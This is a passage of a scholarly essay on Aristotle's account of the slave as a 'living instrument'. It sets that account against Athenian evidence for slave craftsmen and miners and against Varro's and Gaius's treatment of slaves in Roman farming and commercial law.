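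He adds that "for the sake of" can refer either to an aim or to whoever benefits, as medicine exists for the sake of both health and the patient. In I.4 Aristotle says that the slave assists with action, and in the *Ethics* he says that the slave exists for the master. These claims are compatible if the action is the aim and the master is the one who benefits. When the slave lays out the cloak, for example, the aim is for the master to go out to the Assembly, and the master benefits by keeping warm.

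In *Parts of Animals* I.5 (645b14–20), Aristotle comes closer to the language of *Politics* I.4. He says that every instrument and every part of the body exists for something, and that each part of the body exists for an action (*praxis*). The whole body must therefore exist for a complex action. A saw exists for the sake of sawing, which is a kind of use, and not the other way round. In the same way, the body exists for the soul, and each part of the body for its own work.

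Together these passages imply an argument that Aristotle never states. A man's body exists for his actions, and his slave is a separated part of his body, so his slave exists for his actions. This argument is better than the one in I.4 in that it does not depend on the two meanings of "possession". It also suggests why the slave's work might count as the master's action, since when a man's hand picks up a cloak, we say that the man picks it up.

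However, "action" covers much more in the biology than in the *Ethics*, where animals have no share in it. Later in the same chapter of *Parts of Animals*, Aristotle's examples of the affections and actions of animals include growth, mating, waking, sleep and walking. The biology therefore shows only that a slave, if he really were a part of his master's body, would exist for the sake of whatever the master does as a living creature. This broader sense of "action" fits one of the examples in I.4 better than the sense in the *Ethics* does, because a bed is an instrument for sleeping, and sleep is on Aristotle's list.

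But on this wider meaning, action does not contrast with production. Aristotle's example of an instrument is a saw, and sawing produces planks, so in I.4 he would have to class the saw with the shuttle as an instrument of production. A weaver's hands are parts of his body, and they make cloth. If the slave is like a part of the body, he exists for the master's activities, but those activities may include making things.

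What Aristotle says about the hand in *Parts of Animals* IV.10 (687a) makes this more likely. Anaxagoras, an earlier philosopher, had said that human beings are the most intelligent animals because they have hands. Aristotle replies that they have hands because they are the most intelligent, since it makes more sense to give flutes to someone who can already play than to teach flute-playing to anyone who happens to own flutes. Nature gave the hand, he says, to the animal that can learn the most arts, and arts are capacities to make things. So if the slave resembles the hand, as the shared phrase "an instrument before instruments" suggests, he should be as useful in a workshop as in a bedroom. (The hand is also a flexible comparison. In *On the Soul* III.8 Aristotle compares it to the soul itself.)

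The comparison with a craftsman and his instrument raises a similar difficulty, because a carpenter's chisel is an instrument of production. If the slave is to his master as the chisel is to the carpenter, we might expect the slave to help with production too. Aristotle could reply that in the *Ethics* he is interested only in the fact that the carpenter uses the chisel and owes it nothing in return. That is fair, since an analogy need not hold in every respect. But then he can compare the slave with an instrument of either kind, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether the slave is an instrument of production or of action.

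The analogy therefore explains for whose sake the slave works, but not why the work should serve action rather than production. Aristotle's only argument for the second point is in I.4.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A body has no life apart from its soul. In *On the Soul* II.1 Aristotle says that we need not ask whether soul and body are one, any more than whether a piece of wax and the shape stamped on it are one. It is therefore natural for him to say that soul and body "are not two", but strange to say it of a master and his slave. When the master dies, the slave goes on living and passes to the heirs. Aristotle also grants that the slave has a soul of his own when he calls him a "living" instrument, since the Greek word, *empsychon*, literally means "ensouled".

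A slave can also change masters, but Aristotle thinks each soul must use its own body. In *On the Soul* I.3 he criticises the Pythagoreans for stories in which any soul can enter any body. He says this is like claiming that carpentry could enter into flutes, because each art must use its own instruments. Some slaves were also freed. Schofield mentions that Aristotle's own will provided for freeing several of his slaves, and thinks it unconvincing to suppose that these were natural slaves. Even so, a slave can survive being freed, unlike a hand that is cut off.

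Aristotle might answer that the master need not supply the slave's whole soul. As *Body and Soul in Aristotle* explains, Aristotle sometimes thinks of the soul as a set of capacities, such as nutrition, perception and thought, in which the others depend on nutrition but nutrition can exist without them. A natural slave can digest, perceive and follow other people's reasoning. He lacks the ability to deliberate, so perhaps the master is only the missing part of his soul.

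This answer makes the master less like a soul ruling a body and more like reason ruling desire, because a natural slave, unlike a body, can understand his ruler's reasons. Heath points out that in I.13 Aristotle criticises people who say that masters should only give slaves orders, because he thinks slaves need admonition even more than children do. Admonition is closer to how the intellect deals with the appetites, which Aristotle calls the rule of a statesman or a king. W. W. Fortenbaugh, whom Lockwood cites, therefore argued that reason and desire are a better model for master and slave than soul and body. Nicholas Smith objected that Aristotle seems to use reason and desire as his model for husband and wife. Smith is probably right about what Aristotle intended, since I.5 connects a master's rule with the soul's rule over the body. But Fortenbaugh's model fits Aristotle's description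 of the natural slave better. If natural slaves can follow reasons, then by the standards of I.5 they should come under a gentler kind of rule.

### Friendship with a slave

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a master cannot be friends with a slave as a slave, but can be friends with him as a human being. He reasons that there seems to be some justice between any human being and any other who can share in law or make an agreement, and that where there is justice there can be friendship. Some Athenian slaves did make agreements of a sort, such as paying their owners a fixed sum to live apart from them.

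Distinguishing between what is true of a person under one description and under another is often harmless. A man may owe his doctor money as a patient and loyalty as a friend, and he can meet both obligations. But a master who beats his slave without cause seems to wrong him as a human being, though not as a slave. Both descriptions apply to the same person, so the distinction does not settle whether the master should stop. Schofield calls the air of compromise in Aristotle's answer "quite bogus", arguing that the two descriptions have contradictory consequences and so, on Aristotle's own account, should not both apply to one person. Ernest Barker, whom Lockwood quotes, thought that the distinction was impossible and that Aristotle had refuted his own theory in stating it.

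Lockwood tries to make the master's friendship with his slave less puzzling by suggesting that it is perhaps more like the liking people have for a lifeless thing, which cannot return their affection. The reason is that Aristotle holds that neither children nor slaves are capable of choice, which friendship in the full sense seems to require. The suggestion does not fit the passage well, because Aristotle bases the friendship on the slave's ability to share in law and make agreements, which a lifeless thing cannot do.

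In *Politics* I.6, Aristotle says without qualification that a natural master and a natural slave are friends because they have the same interest. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that master and slave are not two, since friendship normally needs two people. In *Nicomachean Ethics* IX.4, he doubts whether a man can be a friend to himself, and says it seems possible only "in so far as he is two or more" (translation from *Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*).

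Schofield also defends the phrase "living instrument", starting from a puzzle in *Politics* I.13. Aristotle asks whether a slave has any virtue besides being useful. If he does, it is unclear how he differs from a free man, but it would be odd if he did not, since he is a human being with some share in reason. Aristotle solves this by allowing him the little courage and self-control that his work requires. Only human beings can have these virtues, so one must be human to be a good living instrument of this kind. Schofield concludes that "living instrument" describes an activity that Aristotle thinks is characteristic of certain human beings, and does not name a species.

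On this view a slave can show some initiative and still be an instrument. Schofield compares him to a sheepdog, which makes its own decisions among the sheep although its function is to help the shepherd. Being an instrument also does not rule out friendship between a slave and his master. Schofield says that Aristotle puts too much weight on the word "instrument" in the *Ethics*, but sees in *Politics* I.13 that he must also consider what follows from "living".

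Schofield is right that someone can be both an instrument and a human being, as the ship's lookout in I.4 is. But the lookout stops being the pilot's instrument when his watch ends, whereas a natural slave by definition belongs to someone else by nature and is never off duty. "Living instrument" may describe an activity, as Schofield says, but Aristotle treats that activity as taking up a whole life. Schofield's defence shows that Aristotle did not think of slaves as another kind of animal, but it does not show that his two answers about friendship are consistent, because they depend on what a master owes his slave, which is still unclear.

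Aristotle must also explain why someone who cannot plan his own life should have to serve another person's plans. Children cannot plan their lives either, and Aristotle thinks that a father should rule them for their own good. Schofield replies on Aristotle's behalf that a child will one day have purposes of his own, but a natural slave never will. On this account, the slave is better off with a sensible programme of tasks, such as cooking lunch and hoeing the turnips, that lets him share in his master's life. Charles Kahn, in comments published with Schofield's paper, objects that such a person might need care, but it does not follow that anybody should own him or that it is in his interest to toil for others.

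### The same benefit and a common benefit

Kahn's objection is relevant to a second apparent conflict between the *Ethics* and the *Politics*. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.10 Aristotle says a master's rule over slaves is like a tyranny because it serves the master's interest, and he compares it to the way Persian fathers treat their sons. In the *Politics* he says slavery benefits the natural slave as well. Some scholars attribute the conflict to Aristotle's social prejudices or to a change of mind. Others think he contradicted himself deliberately, as a hidden criticism of slavery.

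Lockwood argues that there is no contradiction. When Aristotle denies that master and slave have a *common* benefit, he means that they are not two people with a shared goal. When he says that they have the *same* benefit, he means that the slave is a part of his master, and whatever is good for the whole is good for the part. Two business partners have a common interest in their profits, but a man and his right hand do not have a common interest in the hand's health, because the only interest is the man's.

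Aristotle's wording mostly supports Lockwood. In Jowett's translation of *Politics* I.2, master and slave have "the same interest". The translation in Macmillan's *Reading the American Past* has "a common interest", which would make Aristotle contradict the *Ethics*. The Greek is *tauto*, "the same thing". A sentence in *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.11 supports Lockwood more than he realises. He translates it as saying that the user benefits in all three pairs, but the Greek clearly means that the instrument, the body and the slave benefit from their users, as in the version in *The Complete Aristotle*. So even in the *Ethics* Aristotle thinks the slave gains something from his master, perhaps as a saw gains from a carpenter who keeps it sharp and dry.

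Lockwood's argument has two other problems. He says he can find no place where Aristotle calls the relation of master and slave a partnership. But in I.2 (1252b9–10) Aristotle says that the household first arises from "these two partnerships" (*koinoniai*), meaning those of man and woman and of master and slave. Jowett translates the word as "relationships", which hides the conflict with the *Eudemian Ethics*. Aristotle also says that a young child is like a part of his father, yet he thinks father and child form a partnership with a common benefit. Lockwood therefore accepts that being a part of someone is not enough to rule out a partnership. He replies that a son grows up to belong to himself, whereas a natural slave never does. But Aristotle defines a natural slave as someone who does not belong to himself, so the conclusion that master and slave have the same benefit holds only for someone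 who already fits that definition.

Lockwood also asks why Aristotle preferred slaves to hired servants, and answers with a comparison to cars. Someone who rents a car for a day doesn't care what will happen to it in ten years, but a conscientious owner does, and Aristotle seems to think that a natural slave needs someone with an owner's interest in him. The difference between owning and hiring is real, but Athenian owners often hired out their slaves, so a slave might spend his days with people who had only a renter's interest in him. Lockwood does not think that any of this makes slavery just or beneficial. He thinks Aristotle's mistake is to treat a human being as a thing, and that being consistent about it does not excuse him.

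The principle that the same thing benefits part and whole is doubtful. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous foot helps the patient but not the foot. A man in debt who sells his slave to a mine owner gets the money, while the slave may lose his health and his life. Kahn calls Aristotle's argument here "quite specious", and Aristotle himself claims much less in III.6, where he says the slave benefits only incidentally. The master looks after him because mastery cannot last if the slave is destroyed. This gives the master a reason to keep his slave alive and fit for work, but no reason to care about anything else the slave might want.

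Aristotle evidently knew that slaves' wishes could differ from their masters', since in Politics VII.10 he recommends offering all slaves freedom as a reward. Schofield credits Myles Burnyeat with an explanation of how this can be consistent with the theory of natural slavery. Natural slaves would usually prefer to be free, even though Aristotle thinks freedom would be worse for them, so promising it makes them work harder, which benefits their masters. But the promise works only because the slave has a wish of his own that differs from his master's, and in this respect the two are separate.

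## Slaves who made things in fourth-century Athens

Aristotle concludes in I.4 that the slave assists with action, yet many slaves in the city where he taught worked in production. They made knives, couches, shoes and cloth, and dug silver ore in southern Attica. A slave who makes shoes produces something beyond the use of him, so by Aristotle's own test he is an instrument of production, like a shuttle, and not an instrument of action, like a coat. Either Aristotle left a large part of Athenian slavery out of his definition, or he was wrong about what those slaves were for.

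### Knives, couches, shoes and silver

The fullest account of a slave workshop comes from the orator Demosthenes, who lost his father at seven and sued his guardians in the 360s, after he came of age. His speech *Against Aphobus 1* lists what his father left, including 32 or 33 slaves who made what A. T. Murray's translation (1939) calls swords, though the Greek word also means knives. Most were worth five or six minae each, and together they brought in a net 30 minae a year. Another twenty slaves, held as security for a loan of 40 minae, made couches and brought in 12 minae a year. A mina was 100 drachmas and a drachma was six obols, so each knife-maker earned his owner about an obol and a half a day, and each couch-maker about an obol.

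Aeschines described a smaller workshop in *Against Timarchos*, a prosecution speech of 346/5 BCE. He accused the politician Timarchus of squandering an inheritance that included nine or ten slave shoemakers. Each shoemaker paid his owner two obols a day, and the foreman paid three. The estate also had a woman who made fine cloth for the market and a man who wove patterned fabrics. In his 2001 translation and commentary on the speech, Fisher explains that many slave craftsmen in Athens worked more or less independently, in small workshops or alone.

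The largest figures are for the silver mines. In *Ways and Means*, written in the 350s, Xenophon proposed that the city buy slaves until it had three for every citizen, and hire them out to mining contractors. To show that this would be profitable, he cites private owners who had done it. Nicias, the general who died in 413, had owned a thousand men in the mines. He hired them out to Sosias, a Thracian, who paid him an obol a day for each man and had to replace any he lost. Hipponicus had 600 men on the same terms and Philemonides had 300. By Xenophon's reckoning, a thousand men would bring in ten talents a year. Demosthenes valued his father's whole estate at about fourteen talents.

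### What the speeches and the treatise can prove

Demosthenes and Aeschines were trying to win court cases, not to describe the Athenian economy. Demosthenes wanted his guardians to pay him what they owed, so he gained from a high valuation of the workshops. One guardian reported 11 minae a year from the half of the knife-makers that remained after a sale, where Demosthenes expected 15. Aphobus, who had managed the workshop for two years before that, reported no profit. According to Demosthenes, he sometimes said that the shop had been idle and sometimes that Milyas, a freed slave, had been in charge of it.

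The quarrel was about profits, however, not whether the craftsmen had existed. Demosthenes says that all the guardians admitted his father had left the couch-makers and had earned 12 minae a year from them. He also argues that his father must have left iron and ivory, because so many workmen could have produced nothing without them. This argument works only if the jurors find nothing strange in a man owning more than fifty craftsmen. It does not show that many Athenians owned so many, since Demosthenes says his guardians had agreed to a tax rate that put him among the richest men in the city.

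Aeschines also had a reason to exaggerate, since a larger inheritance made Timarchus look worse for having spent it. He called a witness to say that Timarchus' father had left the slaves, and challenged Timarchus to produce them if he denied selling them. Fisher says that the speeches Aeschines and Demosthenes published from their later trials, in 343 and 330, are full of lies and evasions, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact number of shoemakers here. But Fisher finds that rich Athenians of the period normally had a mixture of land, workshops, mining interests and loans, and Aeschines needed to describe an inheritance that his jurors would find believable. Such lists of property mention slaves with workshops and not with farms, but Fisher warns against reading much into this, since it may be because slaves were the main asset of a workshop and land was the main asset of a farm.

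Xenophon's figures are weaker evidence than those in the speeches. He says his readers have "heard long ago" about Nicias' thousand men, and he was writing more than fifty years after Nicias died. The numbers are round, and two of them give suspiciously neat sums, since 600 men at an obol a day bring in exactly one mina and 300 men half a mina. Xenophon was also promoting a scheme that would look better if hiring out slaves seemed profitable. His claim that owners still hired out many men to the mines in this way is more reliable, because Athenian readers could have checked it.

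Inscriptions from the 330s, when Aristotle was teaching in Athens, do not have this kind of bias. They record freed slaves, often with their occupations. Fisher reports that wool-workers are the largest group, with fifty, most of them with women's names. The lists cover only slaves who were freed, and we cannot tell from "wool-worker" whether a woman spun and wove for her owner's family or for customers.

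So slaves who produced goods were a familiar part of Athenian life, and rich men lived partly on these slaves' earnings. No surviving source gives the proportion of slaves who did such work. El Nabolsy (2019), in *Aristotle on Natural Slavery*, follows the view that domestic slaves were the most numerous group, but adds that they were responsible for making wool and cloth as well as for housework. Their numbers therefore support Aristotle less than they might seem to.

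### What Aristotle says about slaves' work

Aristotle knew that slaves practised crafts. In *Politics* III.5 he says that in some places in earlier times craftsmen were slaves or foreigners, and that this is why most of them still are. In III.4 he says there are several kinds of slave because there are several kinds of work, and one kind he lists is people who live by their hands, including craftsmen. So when he wrote I.4, he can't have believed that slaves only laid out cloaks and made beds.

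Most of the work Aristotle mentions in *Politics* I.7 is domestic. A man in Syracuse used to charge a fee to teach slaves their everyday duties, and Aristotle suggests that such lessons might extend to cookery and similar services. Some of these duties are more honoured and others more necessary. He calls all this the slave's knowledge. He thinks so little of the master's knowledge that he is content to leave it to a steward while the master takes up politics or philosophy. But if slaves serve action by giving their master free time, a slave shoemaker who pays his master two obols a day may contribute as much to action as a steward does.

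In I.13 (1260a36–b2) Aristotle separates the slave from the craftsman. After saying that slaves need a little virtue, he asks whether craftsmen need it too, since they often do bad work through lack of self-control. He answers that a slave shares his master's life, whereas a craftsman is further away and needs virtue only to the extent that he is in a kind of limited slavery. He adds that some people are slaves by nature, but no one is a shoemaker or any other kind of craftsman by nature.

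Timarchus' shoemakers fit Aristotle's account badly. They were both slaves and craftsmen, and if they worked as independently as Fisher thinks such slaves often did, they shared no more of their owner's life than a free shoemaker would. Aristotle could consistently say that such a man is a slave by nature and a shoemaker by training, since people learn to make shoes. But the man's daily work would still be production, while Aristotle defines a slave as an instrument of action.

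In III.5 (1278a11–13), Aristotle distinguishes slaves from craftsmen and labourers by whom they serve, not by whether they serve action or production. Among the people who do necessary work, he says, those who do it for one person are slaves, and those who do it for the community are craftsmen and labourers. On this account a slave might make shoes all day, provided he made them for his master.

*Politics* VII.10 is the most awkward passage for the definition. Aristotle says that in the best city the farm workers should ideally be slaves, drawn from different peoples and not high-spirited, so that they will be useful for work and unlikely to rebel. Some would belong to citizens and work on private land, and the rest would belong to the city and work on common land. These slaves would make a product, because a harvest is separate from the labour of growing it, as cloth is separate from the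 movement of the shuttle. Aristotle designed this city himself, so its farm slaves can't be dismissed as an Athenian practice he did not approve of, as Demosthenes' knife-makers might be.

### One weaver and two cloaks

One example is enough to compare the several ways interpreters can answer the objection. Suppose a slave woman weaves a cloak, and her master wears it to the Assembly that winter. In spring she weaves another on the same loom, and he sells it. This was probably ordinary. Fisher says that in many Greek households the free women and their slaves made cloth for the market as well as for the family. In a conversation from Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, reproduced in part on the website *For Work / Against Work*, Socrates names men who live well by making bread, cloaks and jackets. The householder he is talking to replies that these men buy foreign slaves, although he agrees that members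 of his own household know how to make the same things.

Aristotle may be defining the purpose of owning a slave, not the purpose of each task. The master keeps a woman who weaves so that he and his family can live, and living is action. This reading fits the cloak she makes for him, since wearing it produces nothing further. But accepting it means setting aside Aristotle's own test, which puts the weaver in the same class as her shuttle, an instrument of production. If the family's need for cloaks makes her an instrument of action, it should make the shuttle one too.

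Aristotle's discussion of exchange in Politics I.9 applies to the cloak that the master sells. He says a shoe can be worn or exchanged, but exchange is not its proper use, because nobody makes shoes in order to exchange them. He accepts exchange when it supplies what a household lacks, and objects to trade that aims at money without limit. So the weaver still serves the household's life if the master sells the cloak to buy grain, but not if he sets her to weave for profit. Her work is the same in either case, so whether she is an instrument of action depends on what he does with the money. In practice, an owner kept all his money together. The 30 minae from the knife-makers could have paid for grain, a dowry or more ivory.

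This reading also includes too much. Nicias might have paid for his political career with the money Sosias gave him, in which case a thousand men underground, most of whom he had probably never met, would count as his assistants with action. Aristotle's contrast between action and production would then exclude no slave. The reading is a plausible explanation of why rich Athenians owned slaves, but it cannot explain why Aristotle thinks the slave is a different kind of instrument from the shuttle.

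Some interpreters limit the definition to household servants. Swanson (1992), in *The Public and the Private in Aristotle's Political Philosophy*, argues that Aristotle has in mind a few domestic servants who share in the life of the family, not field hands. She notes that he writes much more about household slavery than about slaves owned by the city. She also cites his remarks in Book II that people take less care of what many own, and that servants in a large staff neglect their duties because each expects another to do them. A small household would therefore be better for both master and slave. Swanson acknowledges the farm slaves of VII.10 but does not think Aristotle is defending their enslavement in Book I.

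I.13 supports her, since there the slave shares the master's life and the craftsman does not. But limiting the definition to domestic servants still includes people who make things. The weaver lives and works in the house, and she makes a cloak in winter and another in spring. Even the line between house and workshop was unclear, since Demosthenes says that his father left the couch-makers "in the house" and that the guardians went on selling ivory and iron from it. We could narrow the definition further, to servants who make nothing, but that would exclude the cook, whom Aristotle includes in I.7. It would also cover the weaver only when she did other chores, such as making the beds.

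In *Politics* III.5, slaves do necessary work for one person and craftsmen do it for the public. By this distinction, the enslaved weaver works as a slave when she makes a cloak for her master and as a craftsman when she makes one for the market. Aristotle would presumably reply that she still works for her master, who takes the money. That is true, but on that account she is a slave because he owns her, whatever she makes and whoever wears it.

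It is also possible that slaves who practise crafts are not slaves by nature. An art requires correct reasoning, so a woman with the art of weaving may reason too well to be a natural slave. *Men at Work* (Nederman 2008) makes a related argument about free craftsmen. Aristotle excludes them from citizenship in his best city because they lack leisure and because he thinks their way of life ignoble and opposed to virtue. Nederman argues that this contempt is conventional and conflicts with Aristotle's own account of knowledge. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle treats productive knowledge as a real branch of knowledge. He says that master craftsmen are wiser than other workers because they understand causes, and that people were right to admire the inventors of the arts.

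Nederman shows that Aristotle had no good reason to think that making things was incompatible with intelligence. His argument applies less well to the weaver than to the master craftsman, however, because in the same chapter of the *Metaphysics* Aristotle says that manual workers work out of habit, without knowing why, as fire burns. If the mistress of the house chooses the wool, decides the size of the cloak and corrects mistakes, the slave may be a worker of this sort. Schofield reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks that someone can use a skill intelligently without being able to deliberate, as children learn skills long before they can look after themselves. He cites cookery (I.7) and shoemaking (I.13) as examples. Cookery is a fair one, but Aristotle contrasts the shoemaker with the slave.

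The weaver who makes cloaks for sale is a harder case if she runs the work herself. Suppose she lives apart from her master and pays him two obols a day, as the shoemakers paid Timarchus. She buys wool when it is cheap, judges what customers will want next winter and saves money for weeks when nothing sells. She is deliberating about how to live, or at least about how to make a living, which Aristotle says a natural slave cannot do. So whether she makes the decisions matters more than whether she sells the cloak. By Aristotle's standard she is a slave only by law, and so was Timarchus' foreman if he managed the workshop.

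Aristotle probably would not have accepted this. In VII.7 he says that the peoples of Asia are intelligent and skilled in crafts but lack spirit, and that this is why they are always subjects and slaves. He would therefore have seen a skilled weaver from Phrygia, in what is now Turkey, as a typical slave. He never says that slaves with a craft deserve their freedom.

Other readers conclude that no interpretation can make Aristotle's account coherent. Ambler, in the passage that Borçin quotes, calls the standards for natural slavery "incoherent even in speech", partly because the slave must have no craft and yet be useful. If he is right, the weaver could not be a natural slave, because a natural slave would be unable to make either cloak. But Aristotle does not say that a natural slave has no craft. He says that nobody is a craftsman by nature, and he is willing to have slaves taught to cook.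 The problem is instead that he accepts skilled slaves in practice, but his definition does not account for the things they make.

The article *Aliens and Monsters* goes further than Ambler. It treats the requirements for a natural slave as so bizarre that nobody could meet them, and raises the possibility that Aristotle did not believe any slavery was just. The farm slaves of VII.10 are strong evidence against this, because an author who secretly held that view would be unlikely to include slaves in his best city and explain how to keep them from rebelling.

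El Nabolsy thinks that Aristotle wrote the theory to justify the slavery around him. He calls a belief ideological when it is so plainly false, given the evidence the thinker had, that only its usefulness to the ruling group can explain why the thinker held it. In his view, Aristotle could not have treated the existence of natural slaves as an open question. Citizens of the best city need leisure for virtue and politics, so other people must grow their food. Aristotle says that slaves or non-Greek subjects should do this work, and since the best city is just, it must be just to make them do it. El Nabolsy sees the shuttles of I.4 as a sign of the same need, because Aristotle can imagine doing without slaves only if shuttles weave by themselves.

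Aristotle might not have worried about the weaver because Athenian owners could put a slave to any occupation, and a theory meant to support them did not need to distinguish between occupations. But the argument from the best city is weaker than El Nabolsy suggests, since the non-Greek subjects whom Aristotle accepts as a second choice would not be the private property of individual masters. The best city needs workers with no share in government, but it does not strictly need the living possessions of I.4.

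Schofield, whom El Nabolsy criticises, denies that the theory itself is ideology. He argues that Aristotle could distinguish a master's rule from a statesman's without claiming that the slaves of his own day were natural slaves. Schofield admits that Aristotle assumed, more or less without thinking, that most of them were, and that this was prejudice. But he thinks the theory could be used against actual slaveholding, because an owner who took it seriously would have to ask whether his slave was "too shrewd and purposeful" to be a natural slave.

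El Nabolsy replies that Aristotle owned slaves in a society that depended on them, and that it is unreasonable to think this had no influence on his theory. He is probably right about the influence, but Schofield's point does not depend on Aristotle's motives. If the weaver's master saw her manage her own trade and still kept her as a slave, he would be acting unjustly by Aristotle's theory, whatever Aristotle would have said. The theory would not protect a weaver who only followed instructions, and her master could sell her along with the cloak.

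## The living instrument in Roman law and medieval theology

A slave weaver who buys her own wool and pays her master two obols a day makes bargains with other people. Aristotle never explains whether those bargains are hers or her master's. Roman jurists had to answer that question, because a merchant who sold to a slave on credit needed to know whom he could sue. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas faced a similar question when he asked whose act a baptism is if the priest is only God's instrument. Aquinas took the idea of a living instrument from Aristotle, but the Roman jurists may not have.

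### Varro's speaking equipment

The best-known Roman parallel comes from Varro's farming manual, *De Re Rustica* (*On Agriculture*). In 1.17 he reports two ways of classifying what a farmer needs to cultivate the land. Some people divide it into human beings and the aids they cannot work without. Others divide it into three classes of *instrumentum*: speaking, which includes slaves; half-speaking, which includes oxen; and mute, which includes wagons. Li Causi (2025), in *Animali e filosofia a Roma*, observes that Varro organises the chapters that follow by the threefold division, so he evidently preferred it.

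Aristotle's distinction between lifeless and living instruments puts an ox and a slave in the same group. Sorting instruments by voice separates them, because a landowner can tell a slave to prune the vines and later ask him how far he got, but an ox can only bellow. By Aristotle's test, however, the slave, the ox and the lifeless tools are all instruments of production here, since their purpose is to grow crops. This classification drops his idea that a slave assists with action.

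Historians have often read the passage as evidence that Romans thought of slaves as things. Juan Lewis (not the Lewis who reconstructed the Athenian rules) questions this reading in *Did Varro Think that Slaves were Talking Tools?* (2013). According to Li Causi, Lewis and János Erdödy argue that *instrumentum* is a broader word than "tool" and need not mean a lifeless object. They take the passage as a neutral list of the kinds of help a farm needs. They also point to the next lines, where fields are cultivated "by slaves, freemen, or both" (translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Farming Friday*, 2016). The free workers include poor farmers with their families, hired hands and debtors, so on this reading a poor farmer and his children would also be speaking equipment.

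The passage names only slaves in the speaking class, but they may be just an example, since it also names only wagons in the mute class, which later turns out to include baskets and jars. If so, the speaking class is closer to Aristotle's ship's lookout than to his slave, because it includes people whom nobody owns. Lewis's reading makes the classification less insulting, but Varro's advice about workers is still unkind. He recommends using hired men instead of slaves on the harsher land (*gravia*, which probably means unhealthy). He gives no reason, but a landowner lost property if a slave died of fever, and not if a hired man did.

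It is doubtful that the threefold division came from Aristotle. A University of Arizona outline on ancient slavery puts it beside Aristotle's phrase in the *Ethics*, and a translator's footnote reproduced by Anno Urbis also mentions his "living tools". Some evidence supports a connection. Varro names Aristotle among the Greeks who had written about farming, and Varro's teacher, Antiochus of Ascalon, combined ideas from Plato's school, Aristotle's and the Stoics. Varro also recommends slaves who are neither timid nor high-spirited and who do not all come from one people, much as Aristotle does in *Politics* VII.10.

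But he credits much of his advice on choosing workers to Cassius, an earlier writer on farming, and the threefold division to unnamed "others". The three classes also resemble Latin grammarians' division of letters into vowels, semivowels and mutes. Vegetius, a later military writer, divides army signals in the same way, into shouted commands, trumpet calls and standards. Li Causi thinks the division may be connected with Varro's own work on language, and finds it less plausible that it came from music. Varro could have known that Aristotle called slaves living instruments, but nothing in the passage requires that he did.

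Some Roman descriptions of household slaves are closer to *Politics* I.4. According to a summary published by the Society for Classical Studies, Latin authors often pictured a domestic slave as an instrument that extends the master's body. Its example is Pliny the Younger's letter about the working habits of his uncle, the encyclopaedist Pliny the Elder. One slave read aloud to the uncle at dinner. Another sat beside him on journeys to take notes, wearing gloves in winter so that the cold would not interrupt the work. The slave who read aloud served his master's life of study and produced nothing separate, like Aristotle's coat, whereas the secretary produced notes and so would count as an instrument of production.

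### Who owned what a slave bought, and who paid for it

The jurist Gaius, in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a textbook from about 160 CE, explains that people acquired things through their own acts and through the acts of those in their power, such as their children and slaves (2.86–87). If someone delivered goods to a slave or formally promised him money, the benefit went directly to the owner, because a person in someone else's power could have nothing of his own. The owner did not have to know about it. But a slave could accept an inheritance only on his owner's order, since an heir took on the dead man's debts as well as his property.

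A free friend could not acquire property for someone else in this way. Gaius quotes a common saying that we acquire nothing through an outsider, and adds that the only doubt was about possession (2.95). A Roman who wanted someone to acquire property for him while he was away therefore had a reason to use a slave.

The older civil law let slaves improve their owners' position but not make it worse, so a merchant who sold to a slave on credit had no claim against the owner. The praetor, the magistrate in charge of the courts, remedied this by allowing several kinds of lawsuit against owners, which Gaius describes in 4.69–74.

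If the owner had ordered the deal, he owed the whole debt, because the seller had relied on the owner's credit, not the slave's. He also owed the whole debt if he had made the slave captain of a ship or manager of a shop and the debt concerned that business. Gaius reasons that the owner seems to have consented to such deals by making the appointment.

Many owners also allowed a slave a *peculium*, a fund that legally belonged to the owner but that the slave managed as if it were his own. If the owner knew that the slave was trading with this money, the trading capital and profits were divided among the creditors, including the owner, in proportion to their claims. If the owner had not agreed to the deal, he still had to repay whatever the slave had spent for the owner's benefit. He was liable for the rest of the debt only up to the value of the fund, after subtracting what the slave owed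 him. Gaius gives the example of a slave who borrows 10,000 sesterces, pays 5,000 of it to his owner's creditor and spends the rest on something else. The owner owes the first 5,000 in full, and the other 5,000 only as far as the fund will cover it.

Suppose Titius puts his slave Stichus in charge of an oil shop, and Stichus buys oil on credit from a merchant for 6,000 sesterces. The oil belongs to Titius as soon as the merchant delivers it. If Stichus sells it for 7,500, Titius gains 1,500 once he has paid the merchant. But if the jars crack and the oil is lost, Titius still owes 6,000, because he appointed Stichus as manager. If Stichus had bought a racehorse on credit instead, the seller could not have sued Titius on the basis of the appointment, because the debt would have had nothing to do with the shop.

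Now suppose that Titius never appointed Stichus, and that Stichus buys the oil in the course of his own trade. Stichus's fund is worth 4,000 sesterces, of which 3,000 is in the oil trade, and he owes Titius 3,000. The table shows how much the merchant could recover in each situation.

| What Titius did or knew | How the judge works out the sum | What the merchant recovers |
|---|---|---|
| He ordered the purchase | The whole debt | 6,000 |
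| He put Stichus in charge of the shop | The whole debt | 6,000 |
| He knew that Stichus was trading with the fund | The 3,000 in the oil trade, divided between the merchant (owed 6,000) and Titius (owed 3,000) | 2,000 |
| He knew nothing | The fund of 4,000, minus the 3,000 that Stichus owes him | 1,000 |
| He knew nothing, but his household used a third of the oil | 2,000 for the oil that the household used, plus 1,000 from the fund | 3,000 |

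Gaius remarks that nobody would be so foolish as to sue for the fund if he could recover the whole debt. He also thinks suing for the fund is generally better than claiming a share of the trading capital, because a slave might have only a quarter of his fund in the trade. In this example, however, the share is worth more, because Titius cannot take out his own 3,000 first.

### Whether the slave manager was an instrument

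The rule on gains treats Stichus much like an instrument. Whatever he picks up belongs to Titius, as if Titius had picked it up himself, even if Stichus wanted to keep it. Gaius also says that no legal obligation can exist between a man and someone in his power (4.78), so Stichus could not sue Titius for a share of the profit.

But Stichus is useful in the shop because he can judge oil and merchants, and the jurists recognised that this took a mind. Paul, a jurist of the early third century, held that an owner could not take possession of something through a mad slave, because the slave, unlike a jar holding its owner's oil, had to understand what possessing means.

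When a slave did wrong, Roman law treated him still more clearly as a person. If Stichus stole from the merchant, the merchant could sue Titius, who could either pay the damages or hand Stichus over. Gaius thinks it would be unjust for an owner to lose more than the slave himself because of the slave's misdeed (4.75). If Titius sold Stichus, the merchant had to sue the new owner, and if Titius freed him, the merchant had to sue Stichus himself for what he had done as a slave (4.77).

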